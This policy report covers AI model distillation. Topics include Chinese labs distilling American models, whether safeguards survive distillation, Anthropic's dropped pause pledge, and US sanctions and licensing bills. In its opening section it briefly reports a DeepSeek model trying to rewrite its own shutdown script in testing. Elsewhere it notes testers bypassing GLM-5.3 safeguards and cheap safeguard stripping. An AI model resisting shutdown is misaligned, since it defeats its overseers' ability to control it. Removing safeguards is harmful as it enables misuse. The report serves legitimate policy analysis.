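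Tests of Chinese models have had mixed results. About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. CAICT, a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk and four lower, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that its monitoring of frontier models in early 2026 showed better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control.

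Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 shows that a safety practice can spread without fully working. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a Concordia researcher thought Zhipu was the first Chinese developer to publicly cite safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Zhipu said it had added request screening, monitoring, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Of these, only the refusal training comes with the weights, and Anthropic's testers usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

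Regulation has spread some safety practices more reliably than others. Chinese law requires companies to label AI content and report incidents, which gives them a stronger baseline than Western companies on some measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance, and that regulators have focused more on political content than on catastrophic misuse. Some interviewees argued that American chip restrictions leave developers with less computing power for safety tests. The official focus may be widening. In September, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which makes preventing loss of control one of its principles and warns about self-improving AI.

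### What a delay costs

Suppose a leading developer wants three more months to test a model before releasing it.

| Lead over the nearest rival | Share used by the delay | Lead left |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25% | 9 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 3 months |
| 4 months | 75% | 1 month |

Edwards and Emberson put the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models at four months. The gap between two leading American companies may be smaller.

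The delay lasts three months in every row, so it would always cost the same if each month of lead earned the same amount. It costs more under a short lead if the last few months of a lead are worth the most. For example, if customers pay extra only for a model at least four months ahead of its rivals, a company with a twelve-month lead can still charge extra after the delay, but a company with a six-month lead is left only three months ahead and loses all the extra revenue.

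A short lead also limits how much the delay can improve safety. If a rival will release the same dangerous ability in six months anyway, the leader can keep it from the public for six months at most.

Distillation makes both problems worse by shortening the lead. But extra testing before release doesn't help a rival that depends on distillation, because it can't start until it can query the new model. If the rival then needs four months to catch up, three extra months of testing delay it by three months too, and the leader keeps its four-month lead. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Rivals can still reach the same ability in other ways when a model is withheld. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploit tests after about four months.

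### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training or delay releases if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards, except in extreme emergencies. A later version widened this exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, in two situations:

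- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

The first promise limits the delay to the length of Anthropic's lead, so if distillation cuts that lead from twelve months to six, it also halves the longest delay Anthropic has promised. A separate promise could help good practices spread. Anthropic said it would make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

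In announcing the change, Anthropic cited competition but also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. It didn't mention distillation. The policy's first version had required protection against distillation attacks even for less capable models, but Anthropic removed that requirement in October 2024 because those models weren't yet dangerous enough to need it.

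Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says it was mainly meant to fix design flaws. Under the old rules, concluding that a model was dangerous could have forced a ruinous pause, so staff felt pressure to conclude that it wasn't. He also believes that some companies close behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes another executive, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

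Critics doubt that this excuses the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to support it or work there. He points out that the old exception applied when a rival crossed a threshold first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross one first. He expects this to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but should still answer for having made the promise.

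Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real, but reply that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation. They also worry that others will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse. The Future of Life Institute found that by July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. This fits the critics' prediction, but similar pressures could have led each company to the same decision independently.

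Events since then suggest that companies can still delay training for safety despite close competition. Liu reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. If this brief secondhand account is right, Anthropic gave up two months, a large part of any lead measured in months, without a binding commitment to do so. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an extended and costly pause, though two months may be too short to count.

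### Zhipu's choice of teacher

Strong safeguards can also make a model harder to distill, as Zhipu found with Fable. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers had turned public data on security flaws into practice puzzles. After giving up on Fable, they had another American company's best model solve the puzzles and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

This helped Anthropic in one sense, because Zhipu didn't get Fable's hacking skill. But much of the copying moved to other teachers. Suppose Fable's answers would have raised a student's hacking score by 10 points, and answers from the best less-guarded teacher would have raised it by 8. Fable's safeguards then lower the student's score by only 2 points. If every provider but one adopted equally strong safeguards, distillers could go to the last one. The less-guarded teacher can also come from the same company, since Anthropic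 still offered Opus 4.6 after strengthening Fable's safeguards. Switching teachers may also make the student less safe, because a teacher that refuses less gives it fewer refusals to learn from.

The case is limited as evidence because Anthropic is the only source and the account makes its newest safeguards look good. It also involves a dangerous skill, which a misuse filter is designed to block. A distiller who wanted ordinary programming answers would have no reason to leave because of that filter.

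### What survives several generations

Claude can influence models whose developers never query it. If Alibaba trains Qwen on Claude's answers and publishes the weights, anyone can use Qwen as a teacher or build directly on its weights. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* calls this a "distillation cascade" and argues that it spreads abilities taken from American models "stripped of safety and security constraints." *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes worldwide adoption of Chinese open-weight models, so many developers could be affected. But *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues only that this loss of safety is likely and doesn't measure how safety changes from one model to the next.

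System-level safeguards are lost when a closed model is distilled into an open one. A developer who then builds on the open model's weights starts with all of its refusals and faults, but one who distills its outputs gets only some of them.

König and colleagues' results for Qwen give a rough idea of how a fault might fade through repeated distillation. Teachers that gave unsafe answers to 92%, 59% and 23% of harmful requests produced students that did so for 60%, 25% and 12%. If each student became the next teacher, these results suggest that the rate would fall from 92% to about 60%, 25% and then 12% over three generations, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. This assumes that a damaged student would teach like a deliberately weakened teacher with the same rate, and that every new student starts from an undamaged copy of Qwen. If the second developer instead built on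 the first student's weights, the new student would start at 60%.

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and a model that passes through several companies may be fine-tuned many times. Hidden traits could also spread more easily in later generations than in the first. Distilling Claude into Qwen crosses model families, which blocks most subliminal learning, but later developers often train one Qwen model on another, and those models may share starting weights.

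Each successive developer can also restore or remove a behavior. Chinese companies have a legal reason to teach every new model to avoid forbidden political topics, regardless of how its teacher behaved. Perplexity, which had no such reason, retrained R1 to answer the questions it had censored. Refusals to help with weapons or hacking are just as easy to lose, so whether they last probably depends less on the original teacher than on whether each later developer tests for them and trains them back in.

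## What rules should govern training on model outputs?

By December 2026, the US government had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an enormous scale but had done little to punish them. It had issued warnings and promised to share information, and Congress had not passed any of the bills that would go further. These measures mostly concern who may train on a closed model's outputs and how to stop everyone else, and they barely address how safe the resulting model has to be.

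### What Washington has done

In April 2026, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signed memorandum NSTM-4, in which he accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to Just Security, the administration committed to telling American AI companies what it learns about these campaigns, helping them coordinate, and developing best practices with them. The administration also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold distillers accountable. Only that last promise could lead to penalties, and it doesn't specify any. A day after the memorandum came out, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

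*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) quotes Kratsios calling distillation a "vital part" of creating open models when developers use it legitimately.

| Measure | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4, White House memorandum (April) | Share information, improve defenses, explore penalties | In effect, but sets no penalty |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283 (April) | Identify foreign distillers and allow sanctions on them | Passed committee, not law |
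| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, S. 5105 (July) | Let AI companies share warnings without breaking antitrust law | Introduced, not law |
| AI Cyber Defense Act (October) | Have a federal agency write voluntary guidance | Announced in the House, not law |
| House committees' report (November 20) | Recommend further action | No legal force |

Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so supporters have tried to attach them to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga filed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to add his model theft bill, and the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) campaigned for it. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried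 to add an antitrust exemption.

The October bill is the mildest. It would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a "distillation attack" and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-model developers depend on. An official definition would be useful because the companies and agencies making accusations currently choose their own.

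After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. Their report groups its recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative to Chinese open models, finding out where Chinese models are in use, sharing information about threats and strengthening defenses, imposing costs on "illicit extraction", and setting durable rules with allies. The section on sharing information and strengthening defenses is five pages long, while the section on imposing costs is about one page.

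The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove. That comparison is about American dependence on Chinese products, a separate problem from distillation, because a Chinese model built without distilling Claude or GPT would create the same dependence.

### How the model theft bill would work

The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a page that tracks the bill. As introduced, it has four steps:

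1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government determines which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" and which have sold access to fraudulent accounts.
2. It publishes a list of those that carried out or directed such attacks in the past year.
3. Within 210 days, a committee of agencies votes on whether to add any that have offended since the first assessment to the Entity List. American technology exports to organizations on that list need a government license.
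4. The president may freeze the offenders' American property and bar Americans from dealing with them, but doesn't have to.

The bill defines an attack as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization to develop or improve another AI model. The distiller must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that forbid training on the outputs. Training that the provider permits doesn't count as an attack. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and timing of requests, or from how the requests correspond to another model's development. Anthropic used much the same signs to identify MiniMax.

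The bill would give private contracts a force they currently lack, because breaking a provider's terms is enough to commit the offense. A California court might refuse to enforce OpenAI's ban on training competing models, but the government could still sanction a foreign company for ignoring it. OpenAI could also widen the offense by editing its terms. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants Congress to stop basing the offense on providers' terms and instead require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction.

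The bill focuses on China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack, which its supporters don't usually mention. A Swiss university that trained a chatbot on GPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms could end up on the public list, but an American company that did the same could not. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and said that AI companies generally distill each other's models.

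The bill may be too narrow in other respects. Its definition depends on how someone queried the model, so a developer that bought saved transcripts might escape the definition unless officials could show that it had directed the querying. The public list covers only the past year. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the agencies took the full 180 days, the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would be too old to include. The one-year limit may be deliberate, since it gives companies a reason to stop now, and the president could still sanction them for older conduct.

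Maldonado also expects the list to rely on AI companies' disclosures rather than independent evidence. The bill forbids the government from publishing those companies' confidential information without their permission, so an accused developer might see its name on the list but not the reasons. Maldonado wants a public summary of the evidence for each name. This is a modest request, given that Anthropic hasn't published the records behind its attributions, and that provenance tests rarely show who collected a student model's training data.

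The bill requires the government's assessment to cover the distillers' methods, ways of detecting them, and the economic and security consequences. Just Security expects the assessment to also show how much each Chinese developer relies on distillation, but the bill doesn't require that. It also doesn't require the agencies to examine whether distilled models keep the original models' safeguards. Congress could add both requirements without changing the rest of the bill.

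### Would sanctions stop it?

The United States had put no company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In late November, the House committees were still recommending penalties. Zhipu is on the list, but the Commerce Department added it in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military.

Zhipu's case gives some idea of what a listing can achieve. Anthropic says the company was distilling Claude in June and July 2026, about a year and a half after it was listed. Export restrictions don't stop anyone from using a reseller's account. But Zhipu was listed for reasons other than distillation, so it had no reason to think that giving up distillation would get it off the list.

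Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes escalating penalties to give Chinese AI companies a reason to stop distilling. The government would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. If they continued, it would bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for AI training, and sanction the individual researchers, executives and resellers involved. As a last resort, it would freeze the companies' American property and threaten foreign cloud providers that helped them. Each step would come with conditions for reversing it, such as verifiable commitments to stop distilling and dismantle their fraudulent accounts.

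Verifying those commitments would be hard. The American government could watch for known account networks with the providers' help, but a drop in detected traffic might only mean the distillers had become better at hiding. Inspecting training data inside Chinese companies would be more reliable, but Beijing would be unlikely to allow it.

The second step, cutting off rented chips, might hurt most. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article relies on unnamed sources, but if they are right, losing those chips would slow Moonshot even if it kept distilling. The Entity List alone doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

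Sanctions would also burden American businesses. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers for links to the listed companies. Freezing Alibaba's or DeepSeek's property would raise legal questions for American businesses that have built products on those companies' open-weight models. A business that had already downloaded the weights could keep running them, but its lawyers might worry about updates, support contracts, or the license itself.

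### China's position

China's Commerce Ministry defends distillation as a standard technique and has promised countermeasures if Washington acts. The state-run China Daily repeated the threat in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (late July 2026).

At the Chengdu talks that month, Chinese officials reportedly took a softer line and were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft. The only public account of this comes from the American side.

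The offer may be worth less than it seems. Providers probably have no copyright in their models' answers under American law, and Sokhansanj argues that ordinary distillation doesn't steal other intellectual property. China could therefore accept the principle and still have no violations to act against. An agreement would be easier to apply if it named specific practices, such as running fraudulent accounts or reselling stolen conversations. Chinese authorities could investigate resellers inside China, which Anthropic can't do. They would be much less likely to agree to restrict distillation itself, since Beijing encourages manufacturers to use it.

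China also has effective ways to retaliate. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* considers restrictions on critical minerals the most serious threat, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths and China has used such controls before. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits would hurt American companies that rely on those models, though the weights already published would remain available.

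### Letting rivals share warnings

Each provider sees only part of a distillation campaign, but American companies are wary of sharing what they know because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. According to one Just Security article, they could probably already legally exchange narrow technical details, such as signs of a fraudulent account network. But lawyers have to assess each case, and getting an opinion from the government often takes months, according to another Just Security article. Some companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, but SpaceXAI and smaller companies aren't members.

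Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, want to remove the uncertainty with the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about defined AI security risks, including distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security. The companies would have to act in good faith, and no more than an "insubstantial part" of the activity could serve another purpose. If sued, they would have to prove that they had met these conditions. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, a tracking page, records no action on the bill since the senators introduced it on July 23.

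The bill has unusually broad support. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) quotes endorsements from supporters including Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Sokhansanj, who opposes most new restrictions on distillation, also favors a narrow exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act sooner than Congress by issuing joint guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014, but a later administration could withdraw the guidance.

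Sharing warnings could harm customers whom a provider has wrongly flagged. If one provider's detector flagged 10,000 innocent accounts and the other providers automatically banned everyone on its list, those customers would lose access to every leading model. The bill doesn't permit companies to use shared information to organize a boycott, so each should make its own decision. However, the bill gives customers no right to be told or to appeal. Providers could reduce the danger by sharing the evidence, such as a suspicious payment method, and checking it against their own records before banning anyone.

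The bill also includes a second exemption that goes well beyond distillation. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce security risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure. The bill's exclusions for price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts apply only to the first exemption, although companies using the second would still have to prove that security was their purpose. Such agreements might make AI safer by reducing the pressure to race, but Congress could help companies catch distillers without exempting these agreements.

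### Five ways to treat a model's outputs

Sanctions and information sharing can help enforce rules on training on model outputs, but they don't set those rules. Each provider currently writes its own into its contracts and, if contracts are the only safeguard, has to check compliance using its own traffic records. Open-weight developers with cautious lawyers obey the terms, but less cautious developers can buy transcripts without agreeing to them.

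Sokhansanj would have the government use existing computer crime law to prosecute people who use false accounts, rather than create new property rights in model outputs. There is some precedent in *United States v. Cuomo*, where a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get protected records from a public website. Prosecutors would need evidence of how someone got into the service, which providers can often supply, but they wouldn't have to prove what a student model had learned. Open-weight developers who obtained the text honestly would not face prosecution under this approach.

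A new statutory right would go much further because it could bind people who never accepted the provider's terms. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed a related measure to Congress that would make intentional distillation a crime when it violates terms of service. A civil right could resemble the European Union's database protection, which for 15 years lets someone who has invested heavily in compiling a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. With a similar right in Claude's answers, Anthropic could sue a developer that had bought them from a reseller.

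Courts would have to decide such cases using provenance tests. Those tests work best when the weights are public, so open-weight developers would be easier to sue than companies that keep their student models closed. Open-weight developers could also break the law by accident, since ordinary web pages contain a lot of text from closed models. Sokhansanj opposes a property right because it would let AI companies control text they didn't write. These problems seem serious enough to rule out a property right unless future tests become much more precise.

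A provider could also sell permission to train on its model's outputs. Anthropic can already approve exceptions to its ban, and H.R. 8283 exempts authorized training. Pricing would be difficult. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the 302 billion tokens estimated earlier for Alibaba's campaign would cost about $3 million. That is very little for data that might save a rival months of work, so a provider would have to charge for the value of the resulting model instead of the number of tokens. It would also need the right to audit the buyer's training data to know how the buyer had used the outputs.

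Paid licenses suit closed student models better than open ones. Once a licensed developer publishes its student's weights, anyone can distill or build on the student without paying the original provider, so the provider would either charge much more for open release or forbid it. A government that wants more American open-weight models, as the House committees do, could pay for such licenses itself.

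Letting researchers train on outputs freely would help people who don't plan to compete. Maldonado wants Congress to explicitly protect academic research, open-source development and security testing. A university or research funder could register each project and confirm its purpose, and providers could check that its requests matched that purpose. But a researcher who publishes a student model's weights can't control what others do with them. Some academic projects would also be disputed because of the researchers' nationality. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a Qwen model on o1's answers as academic work, and many supporters of H.R. 8283 would want to exclude them. A workable exemption might cover publishing methods, results and small models, and require separate approval for releasing the most capable ones.

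### A license that requires safeguards

A fifth possibility is to allow distillation on condition that the student keeps certain safeguards. Google's original terms for Gemma did something similar by extending the restrictions on harmful use of Gemma to students trained to perform like it, but those terms governed what people did with a student rather than how the student itself behaved.

Which students pass would depend on how the license words the condition. Suppose it required that a student comply with no more harmful requests after distillation than before. Of Tang and Yen's three students, Granite would pass (its compliance rate fell from 33% to 25%) and Qwen would fail (34% to 49%). Ministral would also pass (68% to 58%), even though it still complied with most of the requests. If the license instead set a limit of 30%, only Granite would pass. A limit on the final rate seems better,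 because a limit on the change rewards developers for starting with an unsafe model.

CAISI, AISI or a private laboratory could run these tests on published weights. They should repeat them after ordinary fine-tuning, since Shang and colleagues found that refusals learned from a teacher's text could look sound at first and then fade. Testing a closed student would be less informative, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped the request.

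An open-weight developer could promise only that its model would pass safety tests at release. The House committees estimate that someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A license that made the developer responsible for every modified copy would effectively ban publishing weights. A license that covered only the released version would still protect ordinary users, though it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

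The American government would be an awkward enforcer. Maldonado notes that the Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." A license could exempt military customers, but that would weaken the case for demanding strict safeguards from everyone else.

Such a license also wouldn't stop developers who already get closed-model outputs through false accounts. Anthropic doesn't serve customers in China, so Alibaba couldn't apply for one. The license would mainly help developers who follow the rules, such as small American and European companies that now avoid these outputs.

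As a simpler first step, providers could let anyone train on their models' refusals for free. A rival would gain little commercially from learning when Claude declines to help with a weapon. Providers could publish a filtered dataset, which would spare developers the poor results that Zhang and colleagues got from o1-mini's unfiltered answers. They would have to leave out any answers that revealed dangerous details. They would have little need to check who used the dataset or why, and open-weight developers would benefit most.

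### Weighing the arguments

Supporters of a ban argue that companies won't pay for expensive research if rivals can copy the results cheaply. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, told Johnson that China can stay six to twelve months behind for "5 to 10% of the spend". He offered no calculation, and his figure is hard to reconcile with the enormous pretraining runs Chinese developers still carry out. He also thinks China is choosing to hold back, but the report about Moonshot suggests that a chip shortage is constraining at least one company.

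The underlying worry is still reasonable. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model and earns an extra $200 million a month while nobody can match it. It needs a five-month lead to recover the cost, and Epoch AI puts the average lead over open-weight models at four months. But this is a reason to protect only the lead, which lasts months. A ban that expired a year after a model's release would protect nearly all of that income and then leave researchers and smaller developers free to train on the older outputs.

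The national security case is stronger for models with dangerous abilities. Distillation makes each chip more productive, and it may give developers these abilities sooner than they could get them on their own. FDD Action goes further, arguing that distillation lets China get around American chip controls by copying models instead of training its own. That is an overstatement, since a distiller still needs chips to pretrain and fine-tune the student model.

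In July, Sokhansanj questioned how much distillation mattered, partly because Anthropic had attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers. Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek was about 80 times as large. Sokhansanj also saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining hidden reasoning, which would strengthen a trade secret claim, but OpenAI has since described a campaign to obtain it. Neither disclosure shows how much the student models improved, so it is still unclear how much distillation matters, but it is clearly happening on a larger scale than it appeared to be in the summer.

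Competition and open research are reasons to avoid broad bans. If only the leading companies may learn from their models' outputs, smaller developers have to repeat work that someone has already paid for. Sokhansanj warns that this would concentrate economic power in the few companies with the most computing power and user data. The House committees found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with China's on both price and performance, so sanctions that drove out Chinese models would leave many American businesses paying more. Licensed distillation from American closed models could help developers build a competitive American open-weight model.

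American AI companies also trained on other people's work without asking, and they still face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers. This is a powerful objection to giving them a property right in their outputs. If Anthropic can train on an author's book without permission, it is hard to see why a developer who lawfully obtains Claude's answers shouldn't train on them. If both need permission, the AI companies may owe far more than they could collect from distillers.

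The objection is much weaker against rules on fraud. Judge Alsup made a similar distinction between purchased and pirated books in his ruling on Anthropic's own training. By that standard, a distiller who used false names and stolen credentials did something wrong, whether or not training on the text is acceptable. Under rules about access, officials also don't need to work out what a finished model learned and from whom. These are the most defensible of the proposed restrictions, and they would have little effect on honest open-weight developers.

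### How narrow measures could backfire

Toner warned senators in April that narrow measures against distillation may backfire. There are signs of how this could happen. Zhipu has reportedly switched from Fable to less guarded teacher models, and independent researchers no longer get readable reasoning traces.

Blocking distillation could also remove some of the good behavior that comes with it. Student models sometimes become more careful about harming people after training on a better model's answers. A Chinese developer cut off from Claude would still train on something else, perhaps an open model's outputs with weaker refusals. Its next model might be both less capable and less safe. The world would probably still be better off if the drop in capability were large, but the policy would have made matters worse if the drop were small.

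Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study these effects before Congress adopts stronger measures. The questions would include whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities, whether it transfers or removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. To run controlled experiments, CAISI would need a provider's permission to train its own student models on a closed model's outputs.
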